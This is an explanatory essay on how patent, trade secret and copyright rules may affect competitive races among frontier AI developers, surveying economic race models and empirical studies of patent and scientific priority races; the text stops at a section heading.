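# Intellectual Property Rules and Competitive Racing in Advanced AI Development

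## Patents, trade secrets and what a development race is

Intellectual property law gives people and companies some form of exclusivity, meaning a legal or practical power to keep others from using what they have invented, written or learned. The branches that matter most for artificial intelligence are patents, trade secrets and copyright. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, compete hard to be first, and many people who worry about accidents with such models also worry about this competition. The question is whether intellectual property rules speed these developers up, slow them down, or make little difference.

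Economists have long asked a similar question about technology in general. *Effect of Intellectual Property Policy on the Speed of Technological Advancement* (2017) treats whether protection speeds up or slows down progress as an open problem, and notes that most countries had no significant protection until the second half of the 19th century. Few authors have directly addressed the question for AI races. An early attempt, Calvin and Leung's working paper *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (2020), described the possible effects of intellectual property law on the course of AI as having "received little study".

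### One training method, handled three ways

Suppose engineers at an AI company discover that feeding text to a model in a different order during training cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a fifth. The company can patent the method, keep it secret, or publish it for anyone to use.

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A state grants it in return for a public account of how the invention works. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, the invention must be new, not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and of practical use. It must also be a kind of subject matter that the law accepts (patent eligibility). The training method could fail this last condition, because many countries exclude mathematical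 methods and computer programs, and some accept software only where it has a "technical character". The company's lawyers would have to present the data order as a technical solution to a technical problem, and an examiner might still reject it as mathematics.

If the application succeeds, the company gets a strong right. The TRIPS Agreement, the treaty that sets minimum standards of intellectual property protection for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires patents to last at least twenty years from the filing date. The owner of a patented process can stop others from using it and from selling a product made directly by it. That might include the trained model, if a court agreed that a model is such a product. The right holds even against a rival who worked out the same data order independently.

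Patent protection also has gaps. A patent applies only in the country or region that granted it, so the company would have to apply everywhere a rival might train a model. The owner also has to find infringers and take them to court, but outsiders can't see a training run inside a data centre. In certain cases, the treaty requires courts to presume that an identical product came from the patented process unless the defendant proves otherwise. But two companies' models are hardly ever identical, so this presumption would rarely help.

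Lawyers call the exchange of exclusivity for disclosure the patent bargain. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) shows how strictly courts can enforce the inventor's duty to disclose. The drug company Amgen had identified 26 antibodies that help to lower cholesterol, but its patents claimed a vast class: every antibody that attached to certain spots on a particular protein and blocked its action. Other scientists would have had to find the rest largely by trial and error. The Court held unanimously that a patent on a whole class must enable a skilled person to make and use the whole class, and Amgen lost. On the same reasoning, a company that described one useful data order could not expect to patent every order that saves computation.

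Disclosure can also come before a patent is granted. Many patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, often before an examiner has reached a decision. If the office then refuses the patent, the company has explained its method to its rivals and has no patent to stop them from using it.

Keeping the method secret avoids this. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects from theft or misuse while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO's guide to trade secrets lists three conditions that the great majority of countries apply: people in the relevant business do not generally know the information, it has commercial value because they do not know it, and the holder takes reasonable precautions, such as passwords, limits on access and confidentiality agreements. The holder does not have to register the secret, and protection has no fixed term.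 Knowledge of what failed also qualifies. For example, a list of data orders that made training worse would be valuable to a rival, who could skip those experiments.

Trade secret law forbids dishonest conduct: stealing the information, breaking a promise of confidence, or accepting material that one knows to be stolen. A rival's researchers may still discover the data order themselves, and they may generally take apart a product on the market to learn how it works. An engineer who changes jobs must keep the old employer's secrets but may use the general skill and experience gained there, and courts can find it hard to separate the two. The holder also runs the risk that someone who independently arrives at the secret method will obtain a patent on it, which WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets illustrate with the example of a chemical process.

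The choice between a patent and secrecy is not obvious for a training method. WIPO observes that secrecy suits processes a company carries out on its own premises, and that for products with short lives a head start may be worth more than a patent that takes several years to obtain. Both points favour keeping a training method secret. But WIPO also recommends a patent where competitors are likely to make the same invention independently, and AI developers who build similar models from similar parts may well be in that position.

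The company's last option is to publish the method and let everyone use it. The method then becomes part of the "prior art", the existing knowledge against which patent offices judge whether an invention is new, so rivals can no longer patent it. The company itself might still be able to patent it in countries that allow a grace period, usually of six to twelve months. Otherwise, the company benefits only indirectly, through its reputation and easier recruitment of researchers who like to publish their work.

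Copyright protects the method much less than a patent or secrecy does, though it lasts far longer than a patent. It covers only the particular form in which an idea is expressed, and it applies to the company's training code automatically, as soon as the code is written. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* gives the usual American term as the author's life plus seventy years. For code that employees write as part of their jobs, the employer counts as the author and the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. The owner does not have to disclose the code to get copyright, but the owner of an American work must apply to register it before suing. Copyright does not protect the data order itself. The Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* lists formulas and algorithms among the things that copyright does not cover, so a rival can read about the method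 and write new code for it without copying anything protected.

### What makes a race, and why it may be dangerous

A development race is a competition in which arriving first brings a larger reward, so each developer gains from going faster than its rivals. This definition follows *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which describes several companies working on a similar system, each valuing second place less than first and third less than second. The extra reward can come from patents, secrecy, customers who find it costly to switch, or early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. A developer's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of the next developer.

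Competition of this kind often serves the public, as a price war does even though it hurts the sellers. The worry about AI is that companies will cut back on work that slows them down and that customers cannot easily see. Testing a model for dangerous faults, studying how people might misuse it and delaying its release all take time and money that a company could have used to move faster. If one company cuts back on this work, it improves its expected position in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut back too. Once they all have, their relative positions are about the same as if everyone had stayed careful, but their systems are riskier.

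The harm from an accident falls partly on others. Faulty brakes injure pedestrians as well as car buyers, and Askell and colleagues expect AI failures to spread much further, for example if a system with a badly specified goal ends up in control of something critical. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it gives the worst disasters less weight than society would. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this into a formal model based on the economics of patent races, in which each developer gets the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that the speed adds. Race-driven risk, in this sense, is the additional danger that developers accept because they have rivals.

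Drug companies also race, but they generally do not sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. In 2019 they judged these pressures to be weaker on AI companies. If the pressures on AI companies became as strong, the same race would carry less risk, regardless of any changes to patent law.

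*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange between two AI executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was willing in principle to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic head Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks were not binding, but they fit the pattern of companies that would rather slow down together and do not expect to.

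The argument depends on being first having considerable value, and that may be wrong. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research without paying for it and can wait until the market and regulations have settled. Some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues grant this but say they are analysing the more pessimistic case. They also doubt that an AI race must have an end. It may be a perpetual effort to stay ahead, in which companies still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to give up safety for speed. This makes legal exclusivity harder to judge, because a rule that lengthens the lead might reduce the pressure on the leader to hurry but also give every company more reason to compete for the lead.

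### Four answers

Four answers to the main question recur, and more than one of them can be true at once.

**Exclusivity speeds the race by enlarging the reward.** Twenty years' sole use of the data order is worth more than a few months' head start, so each company has more reason to get there first. WIPO makes a similar case for patents, arguing that inventors will hold back if free-riders can take the results. For anyone concerned about race-driven risk, the extra effort looks harmful, at least where it goes into speed. This argument holds only if developers believe that legal protection will add noticeably to their profits.

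**Exclusivity slows the race by blocking rivals.** The owner of the patented data order can refuse to license it. Competitors must then do without the saving, find another method or risk a lawsuit. That would slow the followers, though not necessarily the leader. Some followers would search harder for a substitute, and WIPO counts such efforts to "invent around" a patent among the system's benefits. Blocking also requires the owner to be willing to sue, or at least to make a believable threat, and a company that depends on many other people's inventions may hesitate to sue.

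**Secrecy matters more than patents.** If developers keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them, how long a lead lasts depends on how soon rivals rediscover a method, extract it from a product or hire someone who knows it. Trade secret law can prolong a lead by punishing theft, but it cannot stop independent rediscovery. Patenting and secrecy can increase together. Calvin and Leung give the example of American biotechnology in the 1990s, when court decisions expanded what companies could patent and companies also became more secretive about basic research.

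**Legal rights are minor beside computing power, talent and capital.** Gan calls compute (chips, data centres and electricity) the main input of a frontier developer. A rival who knew every detail of the new data order would still need a data centre to use it in. Calvin and Leung add that investment in AI grew enormously while it was uncertain whether AI inventions could be patented, so patents can hardly have been necessary to attract the money. Patents might still have attracted more of it, and investors may have been counting on secrecy instead. Expensive computing also makes control over methods more valuable, because a method that saves a fifth of the computing bill is worth ten times as much to a company whose bill is ten times as large.

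## How a larger exclusive reward changes speed and caution

Around 1980, economists began building mathematical models of patent races, in which a larger reward draws in more effort. Several authors have since adapted these models to AI by adding the possibility of a catastrophe. In the adapted models, the total size of the reward can matter less than how much of it depends on coming first.

### Why an exclusive reward attracts effort

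Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considers a group of identical firms that want to make the same invention. Each firm decides at the outset how much to spend on research. The more it spends, the higher its chance of success in any given month, but the moment of success is random. The first firm to succeed gets the entire reward and the others get nothing. A firm's expected profit is

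R × h / (h + a + r) − x

where R is the value of the reward on the day of the invention, x is the firm's spending, h is the rate of discovery that this spending buys, a is the combined rate of all its rivals, and r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less. If a longer or broader patent doubles R, every extra bit of h is worth twice as much at the same price, so the firm spends more.

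When more rivals compete, each firm spends less because its chance of winning shrinks, but the invention still comes sooner. For example, if two firms each have a 2% chance of success per month, the invention takes 25 months on average. If a third firm joins and each firm's chance drops to 1.6%, the average falls to about 21 months.

The extra speed is expensive because the firms duplicate each other's work and only one of them earns anything from it. Loury shows that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances of winning. Too many firms also enter. If research has economies of scale up to some point, firms keep joining until expected profit reaches zero, when their combined spending equals the expected value of the reward. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out that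 some duplication is useful when nobody knows which attempt will succeed, but competition can still produce too much of it.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) conclude that competition in research can push innovation past what is best for society. Firms may do research too fast yet take on too few bold projects that might fail. A monopoly can err the other way. In *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert study technical progress in the use of natural resources. They find that a monopoly brings in a new technology later than is efficient, while competition for patent rights can bring it in too early, depending on how much of the resource there is. In these models, haste wastes money but cannot cause a disaster.

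### When the follower gives up

In Loury's model no firm can be ahead, because past research has no effect on the present chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), let firms accumulate experience, which makes success more likely. They assume that research is profitable for one firm but loses money if two firms continue to the end. Under these conditions, a firm that starts even one day earlier faces no competition.

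This happens because a firm with enough experience finds it worthwhile to stay in the race even if its rival stays too. The early firm reaches that level of experience first and then will not leave. The late firm, which hasn't reached it yet, can expect only a loss and has to drop out. It can foresee this on its first day, so it doesn't start, even though its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

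The result changes if the late firm can overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. The invention may require a preliminary discovery, which the late firm could make first by luck. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, so the late firm can catch up before the leader responds. In both cases, firms compete hard while nearly level, and the follower drops out only once the gap is large.

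Later work supports the view that close races are the most intense. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. But in an earlier model without technological uncertainty, presented in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rivals.

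AI development probably allows overtaking, since it involves many steps and developers often keep their newest capabilities private for a while. Followers would then stay in the race if a patent added a few weeks to the leader's lead, but they might drop out if it made catching up impossible.

### The price of a month's delay in Gan's model

In Gan's model, going faster puts firms in more danger, whereas in the classic models it costs them more money. Several developers with equal computing power pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable, and this share determines when it reaches the end of the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge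 grows with time, so a slower developer knows more about how to handle each level of capability when it gets there. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

If there is no catastrophe, every developer ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The prize share, π, is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner. With N developers, it equals Π / (Π + NB). The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly arriving earlier raises the chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.

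Suppose that all N developers are equally far along and one of them considers arriving a month later, which would make a catastrophe less likely. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) if every developer took an extra month. Each developer accounts for one Nth of the danger, so a developer that slows down alone reduces the hazard by only V/N.

In return, the developer receives its final value a month later, which lowers the present value by the discount rate, r. Its chance of winning also falls. When all developers are level, each has a 1/N chance, and a month's delay reduces the developer's chance by κ × (1/N) × (N−1)/N. Multiplying this reduction by the prize, and dividing by what the developer can expect to own (Π/N + B), gives a proportional loss of κ(N−1)π/N.

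The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

If a rule sets the same research share for all developers, they all arrive a month later. They get the full benefit V, their odds of winning don't change, and the only loss is the discount for the delay. The delay is then worthwhile as long as V ≥ r.

Gan's baseline has three developers, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Nr is 0.75% a month, and the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The total of 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The baseline race has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three developers took an extra month that only just met the hurdle, that chance would fall to about 73%. They would reject any month that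 reduced it by less.

In Gan's baseline, V rises with the research share, meaning that a month of delay prevents more danger when everyone is rushing. Developers therefore speed up until V reaches their hurdle or they run out of computing power to reassign. Research cannot exceed 95%, because safety always takes 5%.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
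|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, π = 0.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| π = 0.25 | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| π = 0.75 | 12.0 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| κ halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the prize share has the same effect as halving the contest sensitivity, because the hurdle depends only on their product. Lowering the prize share changes the outcome far more than raising it does, because the developers hit the 95% limit at π = 0.75, which leaves little room for further change.

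In Gan's model, more rivals make each developer race harder, whereas in Loury's model they make each firm spend less. Loury's firms pay the full cost of their own research, while each of Gan's N developers bears only one Nth of the danger it adds by going faster. As N grows, each developer bears less of that danger and has more reason to speed up.

Removing the contest, so that arriving early had no effect on who won the prize, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring, but the share depends on which change comes first. If developers first had to consider all the danger their own research creates, removing the contest afterwards would contribute only 39% of the improvement. The average for the two orders is 65%.

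Extra caution also gives less protection than one might hope. In Gan's model, when every developer must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, developers raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, mostly by taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

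Gan offers these figures as an illustration. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. In the lower case, a 25% chance, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average, so the danger that developers impose on each other explains more of it than the prize does. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest sensitivity can reproduce the assumed research share of 50%. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

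Gan also infers the contest sensitivity rather than measuring it, by assuming that developers put half their computing power into research and finding the κ that would make this their best choice. The resulting 8.3% is how strong the incentive would have to be if developers behaved this way, but it doesn't show that they do. The calculation also can't separate a large prize from a sensitive contest, so Gan has to assume a prize share of 0.5.

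A month of delay is valuable only because safety research continues in the meantime. In a version of the model without safety learning, delay adds danger at every speed because it means more time spent with risky systems. Even a common rule would not slow anyone down in that version. The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. Developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't react to a rival's lead. The model therefore leaves out the follower's decision to give up, which is central to the patent-race models of the 1980s.

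### Reading patents into the model

Gan does not model patents, so reading them into the hurdle is an interpretation, though the older literature gives it some basis. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) models a race in which the gap between winning and losing depends partly on patent law. The loser also earns something when patents protect imperfectly, and both firms' payoffs depend on how long and how broad the protection is. Stronger exclusivity would then mean a larger π, and might also mean a larger κ if the first firm to arrive can patent what the others need. But a patent that forces a rival out of the market lowers N, which has the opposite effect.

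With two developers and κ unchanged, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.5% + 7.5% × π. Even if the winner took the entire value of the industry (π = 1), the hurdle would be 8.0%, slightly below the 8.25% that three developers face in the baseline. Removing a rival therefore lowers the hurdle by more than any increase in the prize share raises it. A more sensitive contest could reverse this result. With κ = 0.1 and π = 0.8, two developers face a hurdle of 8.5%.

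This result relies on Gan's assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. Gan also considers a version in which each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. The hurdle for two developers is then 7.5%, and it returns to 8.25% if the prize grows by a third, from 3B to 4B. The two remaining developers would then race as fast as the three did. The chance of catastrophe would still be lower, at about 60%, because two developers would be adding danger instead of three.

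A patent can block a rival only after someone has obtained it, and until then all the developers are competing for it. The same right might therefore speed up the early part of a race and slow down the later part. Many patents would also only delay a rival or raise its costs, which Gan's model cannot represent because its developers are identical. In that model, developers slow to the pace of a common rule when they give up exclusivity and publish all their findings immediately.

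### Whether a bigger prize brings in more competitors

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) mention patents in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. They build on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams skimp on safety to win, but they concentrate on which teams will enter the race. They suggest that legal protection for inventions made by an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-like ability across all kinds of problems, would dramatically raise the returns to building one and lead more teams to compete. They leave modelling this to future research, but their existing model is enough for a first test of the idea.

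In the version with two teams, a team that invests x while its rival invests y succeeds with probability

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is the best chance that its technology could ever give it and b is the difficulty of the research. Each unit of investment costs c, and the prize is worth 1. Teams want to win, and they will invest as much as they can without expecting a loss. A team breaks even when total investment, x + y, equals a/c − b, which Naudé and Dimitri call its competition coefficient. If the rival already invests more than this amount, the team cannot break even and stays out. In equilibrium only the team with the highest coefficient invests, except in a tie.

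If the prize is worth W, the coefficient becomes aW/c − b. Suppose both teams pay 0.1 per unit, and team A has a higher technological ceiling but a harder start (a = 0.8, b = 2) than team B (a = 0.6, b = 1).

| Prize W | A's coefficient | B's coefficient | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.8 | −0.1 | Nobody |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | B invests 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | A, B or both, 2 in total |
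| 1 | 6 | 5 | A invests 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 | A invests 14 |

In the model, a larger prize draws in one participant when nobody would otherwise compete. It can also change who that participant is, and it greatly increases spending. It never produces two competitors, except in the tie at 0.5. The remark about patents therefore conflicts with the model's main result.

The remark holds up better when the teams have different aims, a case that Naudé and Dimitri also analyse. A wants the highest expected profit, while B still wants to win at any price it can afford. A now invests less, which lets B compete. At W = 0.4 only B invests, as before. At W = 1, A invests about 0.9 and B about 4.1. The larger prize adds a competitor, but the two teams together invest 5, less than the 6 that A would have invested alone in the original version. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much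 they invest in total. The model also does not let teams choose their level of safety separately, so the extra money could be spent on safety as well as speed.

### When firms can stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* centres on firms' decision to stop partway through, which Gan's developers and Naudé and Dimitri's teams cannot make. In the model, two firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward creates a risk of disaster. This risk ends once both firms have stopped, but they keep earning from the technology they have already built.

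If each firm immediately sees when its rival stops, the frontier ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from the starting point. The ceiling is where a firm level with its rival would not think it worthwhile to pull ahead, even if it expected the rival to advance no further. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows its rival will immediately stop too, so neither goes further.

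In one of their examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows at rate β as the firm's technology advances. A parameter γ sets how steeply the firm's share rises when it gets ahead. The firms reach the ceiling when the hazard has risen to β + γ/2. This threshold does not depend on the initial size of the prize. A disaster destroys everything a firm has, so a larger initial prize increases the gain from continuing and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion.

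The steepness of the contest, on the other hand, has a large effect. Fudenberg and Koh plot an example with β = 0.3 and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms always split the prize evenly (γ = 0), they stop after 1.0 units of time, by which point the chance of disaster is 22%. With γ = 1, they stop somewhere between 1.9 units, where the chance of disaster is 44%, and 3.5 units, where it is 78%. Even the most cautious outcome is then more dangerous than it was with an even split.

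The same cancellation occurs in Gan's model, because doubling both the prize and the value of every developer's business leaves π, and therefore the race, unchanged. In Loury's model and in Naudé and Dimitri's, doubling the prize does increase effort, because the monetary cost of research does not grow with the prize. Intellectual property protection that raised all developers' profits in proportion, for example by stopping outsiders from copying them, would not change the race in the two catastrophe models, but protection that moved profit from the followers to the winner would make it faster or carry it further. Higher profits could still speed up development by paying for more data centres, which neither catastrophe model takes into account.

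A company might not learn immediately that its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay and find that if it is too long, both firms can end up racing forever, because a firm that stopped would fall behind, and the danger would continue, until its rival noticed. In their numerical example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. The limit depends on the rewards. If a firm's own progress raised its profits at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the limit would drop to about 11. If rivals' progress also hurt the firm more, at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.25, the limit would rise back to 12.5, because an endless race would be less attractive.

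If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news about the rival's actions does not always help in this situation. It makes stopping first safer, but it also gives a firm a reason to keep going at the agreed stopping time and check whether its rival has really stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) relax the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms can pause and resume, and safety advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises only when the most advanced firm is ahead of safety. They compare two simple kinds of equilibrium, in which firms either race all-out or keep pace with safety. When the hazard of being ahead of safety is low, only the racing equilibrium exists. At intermediate levels both exist, and at high levels only keeping pace is an equilibrium.

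The level of hazard at which restraint becomes possible depends on how much profits grow when both firms advance together. Suppose that safety moves at half the top speed of development, and that equal progress at top speed raises both firms' profits by 4% a year. Restraint can then hold only if the effective hazard of racing is at least 2% a year. Legal rules that shift profit from one firm to the other without changing this joint growth would leave that particular threshold the same. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because if a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only after release, the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds.

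## What races for patents and scientific priority have done in practice

Most of the models in the previous section assume a single prize, with the winner taking all or most of it. Economists have found this assumption hard to test because patent offices publish the winner's patent, but the loser often leaves no obvious trace. A few have found ways around this problem, using letters from patent examiners, a database of protein structures and the history of human genome sequencing.

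### How common patent races are, and what winning changes

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, use the 18 months that normally pass before the American patent office publishes an application. A second firm that applies for the same invention during that time can't know that another firm applied first. An examiner later rejects the overlapping claims and cites the earlier application as the reason. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million examiner documents for such rejections and counted two applications as "patent twins" if they were less than 18 months apart.

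About 10–11% of patents were in such a race. In 2005, the share was 15.7% in computing and 13% in communications, but only 4.9% in biotechnology. Races were therefore most common in fields where people generally consider patents hard to enforce, which would be surprising if strong patents were the main reason to race. Thompson and Kuhn suggest several explanations but do not test them. Computing patents may cover smaller steps, so more firms reach the same step at once. Biotechnology firms may avoid races they could lose, because a rival's patent would shut them out.

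The loser of a patent race usually still gets a patent, but a narrower one. In April 2005, the company Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of identifying events in the heart, and its competitor Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both got patents, but the examiner refused part of what Pacesetter had asked for. Overall, 67% of losers received a narrower patent, and 33% abandoned their applications, compared with about 12% of winners. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn contrast the "winner takes all" of theory with "winner takes more" in practice.

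To measure the effect of winning, the study looked only at applications filed within six months of each other. In races this close, chance events such as a patent attorney's illness could decide who files first, so winners and losers should otherwise be similar. The wins and losses of the 100 largest patent filers did look close to random. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to build on their invention and did 14% more follow-on work, judging by how often their later patents cited the original one. Losers' later patents were less similar to their original invention, which suggests that the losers were inventing around the winner's claims.

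For a company as a whole, winning a race made no detectable difference to research spending or profits. Large firms are in many races at once, and their wins and losses roughly cancel out. *Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) argues that losing a patent race leads a firm to innovate more than winning does, because of its managers' concerns. Both findings could be true if firms that lose a race turn away from that project and work harder on others.

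The method identifies firms that claimed the same invention at about the same time, whether or not they knew they were competing. It also misses any race in which one firm gave up before filing, so it can't show how often a clear lead makes followers drop out, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues predicted it would.

### Whether racing lowers quality

Patent records contain little information about how carefully a firm did its work. Structural biology has better records, because researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public repository that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Most of these researchers want to publish first, and they generally can't see how far along their rivals are.

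Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first released for its protein. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

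About 6% of the low-potential projects ended in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted the same protein structure when the first team's came out. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

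Hill and Stein checked in several ways whether important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size hardly changed the result. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap fell to about 0.5 standard deviations and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. They also looked at structural genomics groups, whose government funders pay them to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about being first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among these groups.

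In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a more competitive project. These answers describe what scientists expect to do, but they agree with the behavior observed in the protein data.

Other teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which usually took a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion when allowing for more uncertainty in the cost of each experiment.

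Coming second does less harm than this behaviour might suggest. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. According to an article by iSchools, an association of information schools, they were nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal. The article also reports that 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both the chance of losing a race and the harm from losing. If people race because of the losses they imagine, a legal change that makes the prize smaller might have little effect until competitors believe the prize is smaller.

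A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, connects this research to the worry that rewarding the first person to file for a patent may lead inventors to refine their inventions less. That seems plausible, but the protein data concern scientific credit and do not test it.

### Whether exclusivity slows later work

A public project and a private company that wanted exclusivity raced to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. The public project moved its deadline up to 2003 and decided to release an early draft, although it had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Many observers credited Celera with speeding up the public project.

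*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) examines how Celera's exclusivity affected later research. Celera protected its data by contract. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research if they agreed not to pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a gene needed a licence. Celera's exclusivity over a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

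Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study for some time. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Companies and laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Some of this difference existed from the start, because the public project had targeted medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones.

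Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. Research on a gene increased in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research interest did not predict which year a gene became public. Several years later, scientists were still less likely to have linked genes in the 2003 group to a human trait or disease. The results are consistent with one extra year of exclusivity permanently losing a year's research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

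Actual patents on genes seem to have done much less. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes were already more valuable than others before they were patented, so a simple comparison would make patents look better for research than they are. In two designs that account for this, gene patents had no important effect on later work, on average.

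By contrast, Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015) that when the U.S. appeals court for patent cases struck down a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often on average. To estimate this effect, they used the court's random assignment of judges, which makes some patents more likely to be invalidated than others. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals, and it came from small firms building on large firms' patents. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) points out that citations are only an intermediate measure of innovation.

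The three results differ partly because they concern different rights. A patent application discloses the gene sequence to anyone, whereas Celera made users accept its terms before seeing the data. Celera also seems to have negotiated most of its commercial licences after the licensee had made its discovery. By then the licensee had spent its research money and was in a weak bargaining position, which Williams considers a possible reason for companies to avoid Celera's data.

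The patents in the two studies also differ greatly. Few owners and challengers will pay for an appeal over a patent that nobody wants to use, so Galasso and Schankerman studied unusually valuable and disputed patents. Sampat and Williams averaged over many gene patents, including some that probably never hindered anyone. So most patents may have no effect on later work, while a few block a lot of it.

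### An experiment with an idealised AI race

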